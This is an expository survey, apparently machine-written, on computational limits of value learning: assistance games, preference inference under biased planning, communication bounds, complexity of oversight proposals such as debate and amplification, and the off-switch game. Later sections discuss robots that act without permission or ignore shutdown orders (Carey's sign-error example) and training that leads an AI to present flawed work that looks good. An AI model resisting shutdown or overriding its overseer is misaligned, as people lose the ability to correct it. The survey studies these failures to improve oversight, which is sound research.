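Solving an assistance game exactly is PSPACE-complete even over short horizons. If the thesis is right and P differs from PSPACE, people can't work out the optimal joint policy in every game, so a model in which they always do can't describe them in general. It might still describe them in easy games, such as the kitchen with two recipes.

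Some psychologists reply that people only act as if they had done the calculations. Chater and Oaksford compare people with birds, which fly without knowing aerodynamics. But van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, point out that an NP-hard task is NP-hard however it is done. Unless P = NP, no algorithm, including an unconscious one that runs on neurons, can do such a task quickly on every input. Evolution can't have stored all the answers in advance either, because people keep meeting new situations. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues consider the idea that evolution has adapted people to make the best use of limited computation, and argue that this only moves the hard problem from the person to evolution.

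Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, prove that for many hard problems it doesn't help people to look for approximate solutions instead. One such problem is to find true-or-false values for 30 variables that satisfy as many conditions as possible. Suppose a fast method always gave an answer that differed from a best one in at most two places. Only 466 combinations are that close to any given answer, so a computer could quickly solve the original problem by checking them all and keeping the best. This is impossible if P differs from NP. The argument works for any fixed number of places.

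In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij report similar results for finding the most probable explanation of a set of observations, a step in many Bayesian models of thought. Finding an explanation whose probability is close to the highest is NP-hard, and so is even finding one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, however low.

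Some hard problems allow good approximations, as the 63% guarantee for one-round assistance games shows. But that guarantee covers only the reward, and an assistant that interprets actions has to predict which action the person would choose. A person who earns close to the maximum reward may still act quite differently from the optimal policy, as the planner that started with the green basket did.

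Van Rooij proposes to solve this by looking for features of everyday situations that make the problem easier. Settling for "good enough" doesn't always make it easier. In the example with variables and conditions, satisfying some chosen number of conditions is still hard in general, but checking whether all of them can hold is easy if each involves at most two variables. People may therefore act optimally in a normal range of situations and unpredictably outside it, much as a bird flies well except in a violent storm. The thesis rules out some models of people but doesn't establish which of the rest is right, and an assistant needs a particular model to interpret what it sees.

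### One choice, two explanations

Suppose the person in the kitchen can each day either eat a biscuit at once or start a soup that will be ready one step later. The food she prefers is worth 2 to her, and the other is worth 1. She looks either one or two steps ahead. If she looks only one step ahead, starting the soup seems to be worth 0. She chooses noisily, following the quantal response formula with $\mu = 1$. The table gives the probability that she takes the biscuit.

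| | Looks one step ahead | Looks two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers soup | 73% | 27% |
| Prefers biscuits | 88% | 73% |

An assistant starts at even odds that she prefers biscuits, then sees her take one. If it assumes she looks one step ahead, its probability that she prefers biscuits rises only to 55%. If it assumes she looks two steps ahead, the probability rises to 73%, and if it considers both depths equally likely, the probability rises to 62%.

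Further observations may not settle the question. A soup lover who looks one step ahead and a biscuit lover who looks two steps ahead both take the biscuit on 73% of days, so an assistant cannot tell them apart by watching this choice, no matter how long it watches. The assistant does worse if it is sure that the soup lover looks two steps ahead. Each biscuit she takes then multiplies the assistant's odds that she prefers biscuits by about 2.7, and each soup divides them by the same number. After 100 days with 73 biscuits, the assistant would put those odds at about $10^{20}$ to 1. It would therefore bring her biscuits, although starting the soup before she arrives would help her most.

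The depth of a person's recursive reasoning creates the same ambiguity. An assistant can infer less when a literal person reaches for bread than when someone reaches for it as a signal, and experiments suggest that people differ in how many levels of such reasoning they use.

### Any values fit any behaviour

The biscuit example allows only two depths. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an assistant can infer if it assumes nothing about how a person plans. They call any rule that turns a reward function into a policy a planner, so a planner $p$ includes all of a person's skills and biases. The assistant knows the person's policy $\pi$ and looks for a planner and a reward function $R$ such that

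$$p(R) = \pi$$

They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner satisfies this equation. The proof takes one line, because a planner that produces $\pi$ for every reward function will do. Watching for longer doesn't help, since the assistant already knows what the person would do in every state.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that generates both. They then describe three absurd explanations that fit any policy:

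- The person wants nothing and acts from fixed habits.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do. Every action they take earns 1, every other action earns 0, and they always pick the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to do anything except what they do, and always picks the worst action.

All three absurd explanations are simple. Any explanation that fits the policy also generates it, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three. The program for each absurd explanation is therefore at most some constant $c$ bits longer than the program for the simplest explanation that fits the policy.

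Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few lines of code and leaves the behaviour unchanged. For example, a person who likes soup and sensibly pursues it would behave the same way as one who hates soup and pursues it by mistake. These two explanations differ in complexity by at most $c$ bits.

The proofs assume a programming language in which the extra lines are short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that a person's true values and planner are more complex than the absurd explanations. They argue that a realistic account of human bias needs a great deal of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The proofs also leave open that a preference for simplicity can favour someone's values over the opposite values, or the reverse. If $c$ is 10 bits and each extra bit halves the prior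 probability, the prior could favour either one by up to about 1,000 to 1. If it favoured the wrong one, no observation could correct this, because both predict the same behaviour.

### Assumptions, new situations and questions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an assistant needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasoning well, and that it can't learn these from observation alone. They note that people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree, so people must share some such assumptions.

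One modest assumption is that we know what people want in certain tasks. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes methods that use such tasks to learn how people plan. For example, drivers presumably don't want to hit obstacles, so a program can use collisions to estimate a driver's skill. In the kitchen, a researcher could pay the person known amounts for biscuits and soup to find out how far ahead she plans. This helps only if she reasons the same way when she follows her own tastes. Georganas and colleagues found that levels of reasoning don't carry over between families of games, which gives some reason to doubt that she does.

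The assistant could also watch people in different situations. If the soup is already made, both options pay off at once and it no longer matters how far ahead she looks. A soup lover then takes the biscuit on 27% of days and a biscuit lover on 73%, so this choice distinguishes the two people, which the first choice could not do. Armstrong and Mindermann note that watching someone act optimally in every possible environment can determine their reward function, apart from its scale and an added constant. But the assistant must know that the person acts optimally. If it knows nothing about how choices depend on rewards, fixed habits can explain what someone does in any number of situations.

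Even an assistant that models a person's bias correctly may not be able to infer enough about their values. Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. Exponential discounting, the standard assumption, can't produce this reversal. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that the behaviour of agents who discount in other ways doesn't reveal enough about their rewards to identify the best policy for them.

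Seeing how a person reaches a decision might help an assistant infer their values. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice matches Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him and judge from his confidence that she will lose. Her decision procedure would reveal which if we knew what its parts stood for, but that is a lot to assume about a human brain.

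The assistant can also ask the person what they want. This is often the quickest way to learn a simple preference, but an answer is another action, and interpreting it requires assumptions about how the person understood the question and arrived at the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change the values people report. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives the example of someone who evaluates computer code and overlooks a security flaw, so that her feedback fits more than one reward function. In some cases, a designer who knows what she misperceives can still work out what she values.

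### Inferring the limits along with the goals

If the assistant considers only a small family of planners, it can infer a person's planner and goal together. For a goal $\theta$ and a planning depth $d$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(\theta, d \mid a_1, \ldots, a_n) \propto \Pr(\theta)\Pr(d) \prod_{t=1}^{n} \Pr(a_t \mid s_t, \theta, d)$$

where $a_t$ is the person's action in state $s_t$. With ten recipes and four depths, the assistant has to solve 40 planning problems instead of ten, although the ones with shallow depths are easier.

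Armstrong and Mindermann describe early work of this kind by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, who inferred preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. Evans et al. also showed that treating all mistakes as random noise can lead to wrong inferences about preferences when a person makes the same mistake repeatedly.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets planning depth change from moment to moment. It uses recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars in a driving game. The program learns one reward function and several policies, each of which adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of later rewards. The pedestrian policies look 2 to 10 steps ahead and the driving policies 12 to 24, or about 2 to 5 seconds. Another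 network then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation. The table shows how often each method's most likely action matched what people did in episodes not used in training.

| Method | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, no limit on depth | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
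| Imitation without a reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Each round of training took 4.0 to 4.4 times as much computing time as with the standard method. For pedestrians, most of the improvement came from simply limiting the depth, while for drivers, more of it came from letting the depth vary with the situation.

The inferred rewards changed much less than the predictions did. Their correlation with the standard method's rewards was about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, not far below the correlation between two runs of the same method. Nobody knows the participants' true rewards, so better predictions don't show that the program came closer to what people valued. In Milli and Dragan's experiment, better predictions didn't bring the inferred rewards closer to what people valued. The inferred depths are also uncertain. Kim and colleagues' measurements of how much each driver's depth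 changed near another car agreed only weakly between training runs.

### How far can a wrong model distort the result?

Some errors are nearly harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a wrong assumption about how noisily someone chooses only rescales the inferred reward. If the person in the kitchen values biscuits at 1 and soup at 2 but chooses half as noisily as the assistant assumes, the assistant will infer values of 2 and 4. It will overestimate how strongly she prefers soup, but it will still make her soup.

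An assistant that is wrong about how far ahead a person reasons can get the order of her preferences backwards. Suppose the assistant spends 10,000 days watching a soup lover who looks one step ahead, but assumes that she looks two steps ahead. It will estimate that a biscuit is worth about 1 more to her than soup, with a margin of error of less than 0.05, when in fact she prefers soup. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong model of behaviour still leads to a well-defined reward function, but not necessarily the person's own. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) finds the same pattern when a program learns from people's comparisons but has an inaccurate belief about the hidden state. More comparisons reduce the random error but not the bias.

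A slightly wrong model often does less damage. If the soup lover looks one step ahead on 10% of days and two steps ahead otherwise, an assistant that always assumes two steps will infer that soup is worth 0.78 more than a biscuit, instead of 1 more. The inferred order reverses only if she looks one step ahead on more than half of days. *Inferring Transferable Rewards* proves something similar in a more general setting. The method's guarantees still hold, apart from a bias, if some reward function close to the person's own would explain the behaviour under the assumed model. But such a reward function doesn't always exist, even when the behaviour departs only slightly from the model. *Supervised Reward Inference* cites work by Skalse and Abate and by Hong and colleagues showing that reward inference can be "highly brittle" when the model is wrong.

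The noisy-choice model still assumes a lot about what people know. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that people who fit it perfectly must know the exact value of every action and err only in choosing between them. The tractable cognition thesis also rules out this knowledge when the planning problem is hard. The paper studies people who are still learning what to do. If the assistant assumes only that they eventually do about as well as the best fixed policy, it can infer their favourite action in each state but not how they rank the others. If it assumes noisy choice instead, it can bound its error in the whole reward function, and the bound depends on how often the person visits each state.

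How much an error matters also depends on how the assistant uses the preference it infers. If soup is worth 1.05 to the person and a biscuit 1, looking one step ahead on 10% of days is enough to make her choose biscuits slightly more often than soup. The assistant then wrongly infers that she prefers biscuits, but she loses only 0.05 each time it brings her one. If soup is worth 2 and the assistant is wrong about her depth every day, she loses 1 each time.

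## Which value-learning proposals do the limits affect?

A machine with too simple a model of a person can get her preferences backwards, but a richer model takes more computation to use. Value-learning proposals differ in how rich a model they use, so the complexity results affect some of them far more than others.

### Four ways to learn what someone wants

| Proposal | Depth of the model of the person | Exact computation in the worst case | Main source of error |
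|---|---|---|---|
| Passive inverse reinforcement learning | 0: she ignores the machine | One MDP per candidate reward, each solvable in polynomial time | She is teaching, or plans less well than the machine assumes |
| Learning from human feedback | Usually 0: she reports her preferences sincerely | Fitting a reward to her choices, without planning around her beliefs | She overlooks something or answers strategically |
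| Assistance with a fixed model of the person | As deep as the chosen model, often 0 | PSPACE-complete | Real people differ from the model or adapt to the assistant |
| Mutual assistance game | Unlimited, but an agreed pair of policies replaces the recursion | PSPACE-complete over short horizons, NEXP-complete if the robot has private information | Real people haven't agreed to the policies |

A passive learner with 1,000 candidate reward functions solves 1,000 MDPs and checks which solution best fits what the person did. This takes a lot of computation if the state table is large, but it involves no beliefs about beliefs, because the learner assumes that the person would act the same way if nobody were watching.

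Learning from human feedback makes a similar assumption. A person picks the better of two answers, and the machine fits a reward by assuming that her choices follow the quantal response formula, which leaves out what she expects the machine to learn. Suppose she would enjoy the saltier of two soups tonight but picks the other because she doesn't want the machine to add that much salt every day. The machine will conclude that she dislikes salt. The formula also leaves out what she can't see. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Lang and colleagues that when raters see only part of the situation, this kind of training can lead an AI to present work that looks good but has hidden flaws.

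Learning from feedback may be hard for reasons unrelated to recursion. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues argue in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* that no system that learns this way can simultaneously represent diverse human values closely, run on a polynomial amount of data and computation, and withstand adversarial changes. The difficulty they describe comes from how much people differ, and it would remain even if every rater were perfectly literal.

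Helping a person over several steps is PSPACE-hard even when the robot uses a fixed model of her. Letting her reason about the robot in return doesn't raise the complexity class, as long as she knows everything the robot knows. Giving up mutual reasoning therefore helps less in the worst case than a designer might expect. The benefits are mostly practical, since a fixed model lets the designer use standard approximations, as AssistanceZero did, and the person doesn't have to learn an agreed policy.

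Deeper models also have advantages. Garber and colleagues cite Shah and colleagues' argument that assistance games are better than learning a reward first and acting on it later. An assistant that learns and acts at the same time can ask questions when the answers matter, and the person can teach it as they go.

### How much must a person and a machine communicate?

The results above concern the number of planning steps. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, instead counts the messages that people and machines must exchange before they agree. Nayebi first circulated the framework in 2025.

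There are $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, and $M$ tasks. Each task has $D$ possible situations and an objective that scores each situation from 0 to 1. In the kitchen, a task might be to estimate how much the person will like a meal. The agents start with different priors and different information. They exchange their current estimates and revise them until, on every task, any two agents' estimates differ by at most $\varepsilon$ with probability above $1-\delta$.

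Nayebi proves that for some objectives and priors, every possible method of communication needs at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, even if all the agents have unlimited computing power. For one person and one robot with ten tasks and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is about 266 bits, leaving aside the constant factor. A million tasks would need 27 million bits, or roughly three megabytes. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable", but this bound supports that conclusion only if the number of tasks is itself enormous. For example, each of the billion situations in a kitchen with thirty yes-or-no facts might need its own objective. The total would then be about 28 billion bits, which would take one person 900 years to supply at one bit per second.

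Nayebi also gives a method that always reaches agreement, using at most on the order of

$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2 \delta^2}$$

messages. The first term covers the messages the agents need to arrive at a common prior. Once they have one, their estimates behave like a random walk with steps of about $\varepsilon$, and the second term limits how long the walk can last before they agree. In the kitchen with thirty facts, one task, two agents and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the first term is about 4.3 billion and the second 1.28 million. A person and a robot who start with a common prior need only the second term, so the number of situations no longer matters. The bound stays the same if each message is just "high", "medium" or "low".

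Without a common prior, some methods can't avoid the dependence on $D$. Nayebi considers methods in which each bit shifts the evidence by only a limited factor and the agents construct a common prior in a particular way. In the worst case, these methods need on the order of $MN^2(D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon))$ bits, where $\nu$ measures the distance between the agents' priors. In the kitchen example, with $\nu = 0.1$, that is about 430 million bits, which would take more than 13 years to send at one bit per second. Other methods might need fewer bits.

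Agents with limited computing power can't calculate their estimates exactly. Nayebi assumes that they can score any situation and draw samples from any other agent's prior, and compares this second ability to a bounded theory of mind. Before the conversation starts, they prepare a tree of samples with $B$ branches at each point, and they add a little random noise to every message. Even with a common prior, the time this takes can grow as fast as

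$$B^{\,9M^2N^7/(\delta\varepsilon)^2}$$

where $B$ is at least $40/\varepsilon$. In Nayebi's example, two agents with a common prior work on one task. Their estimates may differ by as much as 0.5, and they may fail to agree half the time. But the conversation must also look much like one between perfect Bayesian reasoners, which increases the computation further. The resulting bound on the number of samples and evaluations has about 19 trillion digits, whereas the estimated number of atoms in the universe has 80.

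This number is an upper bound for one method, so it doesn't show that two agents need that much computation to agree. Nayebi does prove a lower bound for methods that use such trees. If two priors differ by $\nu$ because of a rare event, the agents may have to draw about $1/\nu$ samples to find the difference. In the example where the number of samples grows exponentially, $\nu$ is about $e^{-D}$, so 100 situations would require some $10^{43}$ samples. But scores lie between 0 and 1, so such a small difference in priors has almost no effect on the average score. It matters only if the rare event is so harmful that the designer needs extreme precision. Nayebi has such events in mind, and recommends that human oversight concentrate on safety-critical situations instead of covering everything evenly.

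### A best case, or too much to ask?

Nayebi calls the model of unlimited agents a best case because the agents reason perfectly by Bayes' rule, report their estimates honestly, lose no messages and face no adversary. It is also common knowledge which situations each agent can tell apart. The agents therefore start with unlimited levels of "I know that you know", which the players in the electronic mail game could never reach. Nayebi argues that if agreement takes this much communication under ideal conditions, it can only be harder in practice.

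A critic could accept the proofs but argue that the goal demands too much, for two reasons. It requires every pair of agents to agree, including pairs of machines, although a user may only need each machine to agree with her. It also requires them to agree on numerical estimates, although agreeing on what to do might be enough. Nayebi replies that the objective can record whether an action is the best one, which answers the second objection but not the first.

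The lower bounds also hold for objectives and priors chosen to make agreement difficult. If someone's taste in soup strongly predicts her taste in stew, a thousand related tasks like these may need far fewer messages than a thousand unrelated ones. But agreement doesn't guarantee alignment, because a person and a machine can agree on a wrong estimate and the definition would count this as success.

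### Complexity as a measure of oversight

Alignment researchers also use complexity classes to compare proposals, and here a larger class is an advantage. Evan Hubinger compared proposals by how hard a question a limited overseer could settle with the help of a powerful AI. He assumed that the overseer can solve exactly the problems in P, that the AI has no computational limits, and that training works perfectly. The table shows the list from *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, which corrects an earlier version.

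| Proposal | Problems the overseer can settle |
|---|---|
| The AI imitates the overseer | P |
| Two AIs debate and the overseer judges | PSPACE |
| Amplification: the AI imitates an overseer who can consult the AI | EXP |
| Recursive reward modelling: AIs help the overseer evaluate other AIs | EXP |
| Market making: one AI predicts the overseer's final view while another tries to change it | EXP |
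| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP |
| Amplification or market making with references to objects too long to read | All problems that an algorithm can decide |

Amplification can reach EXP because a very long computation is a chain of simple steps. Suppose the overseer wants to know the result of a program that runs for $2^{100}$ steps. She asks the AI about the program's state at the last step. She could answer this herself from a few facts about the previous step, which she can also ask the AI for. Step numbers have at most 101 binary digits, so every question is short. She knows the state at step 0, so if the AI has learned to answer every question as she would with its help, all its answers are correct, including the one about the last step.

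A proposal's position in this table doesn't show how much computation the AI needs. For cross-examination, NEXP describes how much an overseer could learn, whereas for a Dec-POMDP it describes how hard it is to find a plan. A proposal can let the overseer settle very hard questions in theory and still be useless if no real AI can find the answers.

Later work tries to reduce the computation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) notes that the original debate proposal assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and that doubly efficient debate drops this assumption but covers fewer problems. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses proofs that an honest AI can produce in polynomial time and an overseer can check in little more time than it takes to read the input. Even an AI with unlimited computing power has only a limited chance of getting a false answer accepted. Running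 20 copies of the check in parallel reduces this chance to about one in a million but takes 20 times the work.

The overseer's effort can be even smaller. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any question debate can decide, the judge needs to look at only about $\log n$ places in the record, where $n$ is the length of the input. This is on the order of 20 for a million-bit input. The debaters may still have to do an enormous amount of work.

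### Does deference survive approximation?

Researchers disagree about how much intractability matters for safety. One side argues that an ideal nobody can compute can't support a safety guarantee, because the machine people use will be an approximation and may lack the ideal's good properties. The other side replies that worst cases are rare and real tasks have helpful structure, as AssistanceZero and the 63% guarantee suggest. They add that designers can aim for an ideal even if nobody can compute it. The best-known guarantee from assistance games, that a robot will let a person switch it off, is a test case for this disagreement.

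Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that could take an action worth $U$ to a person. She knows $U$ but the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let her decide. If she allows the action with probability $\pi(U)$, the robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

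A rational person allows the action exactly when it helps her. Waiting then keeps the good outcomes and removes the bad ones, so $\Delta$ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm her.

Now suppose the action is worth either 2 or −2. A noisy person follows the quantal response formula with $\mu = 1$, so she makes the right decision 88% of the time. The table shows the robot's expected payoff from each option.

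| Robot's probability that the action helps | Act at once | Wait for a rational person | Wait for a noisy person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.36 |
| 95% | 1.80 | 1.90 | 1.66 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.76 |

If the person is rational, the robot can be badly wrong about the probability of harm and still have a reason to wait and defer to them, as long as it doesn't rule out harm altogether. But some approximations do rule it out. If the true probability of harm is 5% and the robot represents its belief by 20 random samples, there is a 36% chance that none of them includes the harmful case, and the robot then calculates no benefit from waiting.

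The guarantee is much weaker when the person's choices are noisy. If a careful calculation would make the robot 80% confident and a rough one makes it 95% confident, the error is enough to make it act without her permission. The threshold is 88%, above which the robot is surer of its own judgement than of hers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct. They also warn against making robots as unsure as possible, because a robot too unsure of what she wants is of little use to her.

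Some evidence suggests that the basic result holds for realistic learning methods. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study a robot that learns a person's tastes from her choices, such as how much butter she likes in a risotto. The robot's exact belief about her tastes is lopsided, so they replace it with a simpler, symmetric one. This robot, too, has a reason to leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences, but uncertainty doesn't ensure that it will defer.

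*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which deference fails completely. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action whatever the person orders, even when she tells it to shut down. This loses 50 points in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the robot and the person can gain in the remaining cases.

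Carey argues that designers will need many approximations because exact reasoning about all possible worlds and values is intractable. For the theorem to apply, these approximations would have to be free of bugs and misunderstandings. This is a strong argument against relying on the theorem alone. But the robot in the example solves its problem exactly and fails because its reward function is wrong, so more computation wouldn't help.

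A cruder method can even be safer. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) compares an ideal robot with one that acts on the preferences that best explain a person's orders. If both robots are wrong about how noisily the person chooses, the error changes the ideal robot's behaviour but not the simpler one's. Neither robot will obey even the person's first order if none of the preferences it considers would make that order sensible.

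*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which an assistance-game agent never stays on when an attentive person would want it to shut down:

- The agent can work out the hidden variable in the model with certainty.
- It controls whether it shuts down.
- The person never requests a shutdown that isn't needed.
- The agent knows everything she has observed, apart from the hidden variable.

Approximate inference will rarely meet the first condition exactly, and the last one fails whenever the human has information the agent lacks. These conditions are sufficient but may not all be necessary, so an agent that violates one might still shut down when it should.

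### When the ideal assistant doesn't defer

Private information can undermine the guarantee even if everyone reasons perfectly. In an example from Garber and colleagues, an assistant has code that will delete a person's unwanted files. The person knows her operating system's version, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

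| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for the human's decision, her best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The optimal assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new. The human then knows that any code she is asked about is new, and the average payoff rises to 1.75. Since this assistant is optimal, approximation doesn't cause the lack of deference in this game.

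Garber and colleagues prove that finding the optimal policies in such games is NP-complete. The problem takes only polynomial time if the person ignores what she could learn from the fact that the assistant is waiting, which they compare to level-1 reasoning. In the file example, this simplification gives the same policies as the exact solution. In other games, however, giving such a person more information can leave her worse off. In one game, it lowers the average reward from 1/2 to 1/3.

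The off-switch game supports parts of both positions. Its guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to a robot that reasons approximately, so designers can't cite the theorem as proof that a particular system is safe. But the theorem identifies what they should check: whether the robot still considers that it might do harm, how reliable it thinks the person is, and what each of them knows that the other doesn't. Designers can check these things without solving an assistance game exactly.

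### Making recursion less necessary

A designer can also try to reduce how much the person and the machine need to guess about each other, for example by letting them communicate directly. In the file example, if the assistant could say whether the code was old or new, the person could make the right decision every time, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever the assistant can report everything it has observed, there is an optimal pair of policies in which it always defers. Partial communication can have the opposite effect. In some of their games, adding one possible message changes the assistant from always deferring to hardly ever deferring.

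Another way is to narrow the objective. Nayebi recommends agreeing on a small set of values and concentrating on the situations that matter most. If only ten of the thirty facts in the kitchen affect a task, the first term of the upper bound falls from 4.3 billion messages to about 4,100. This only works if the ten facts are the right ones, because the agreement doesn't cover anything that depends on the other twenty.

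A third option is a legible policy, one simple enough for the person to predict. In the two-step kitchen, the robot could tell her, "I'll start with meat, then copy your first ingredient." She could then get either meal without working out what the robot believes.

Carey's shutdown proposal, in which designers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, also works without the person knowing what the robot thinks she wants. In the example with the sign error, she can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. This requires one small piece of code to be correct, rather than all of the robot's beliefs. However, a robot with the wrong reward function may still avoid situations where she could give the order, as it does in another of Carey's examples.
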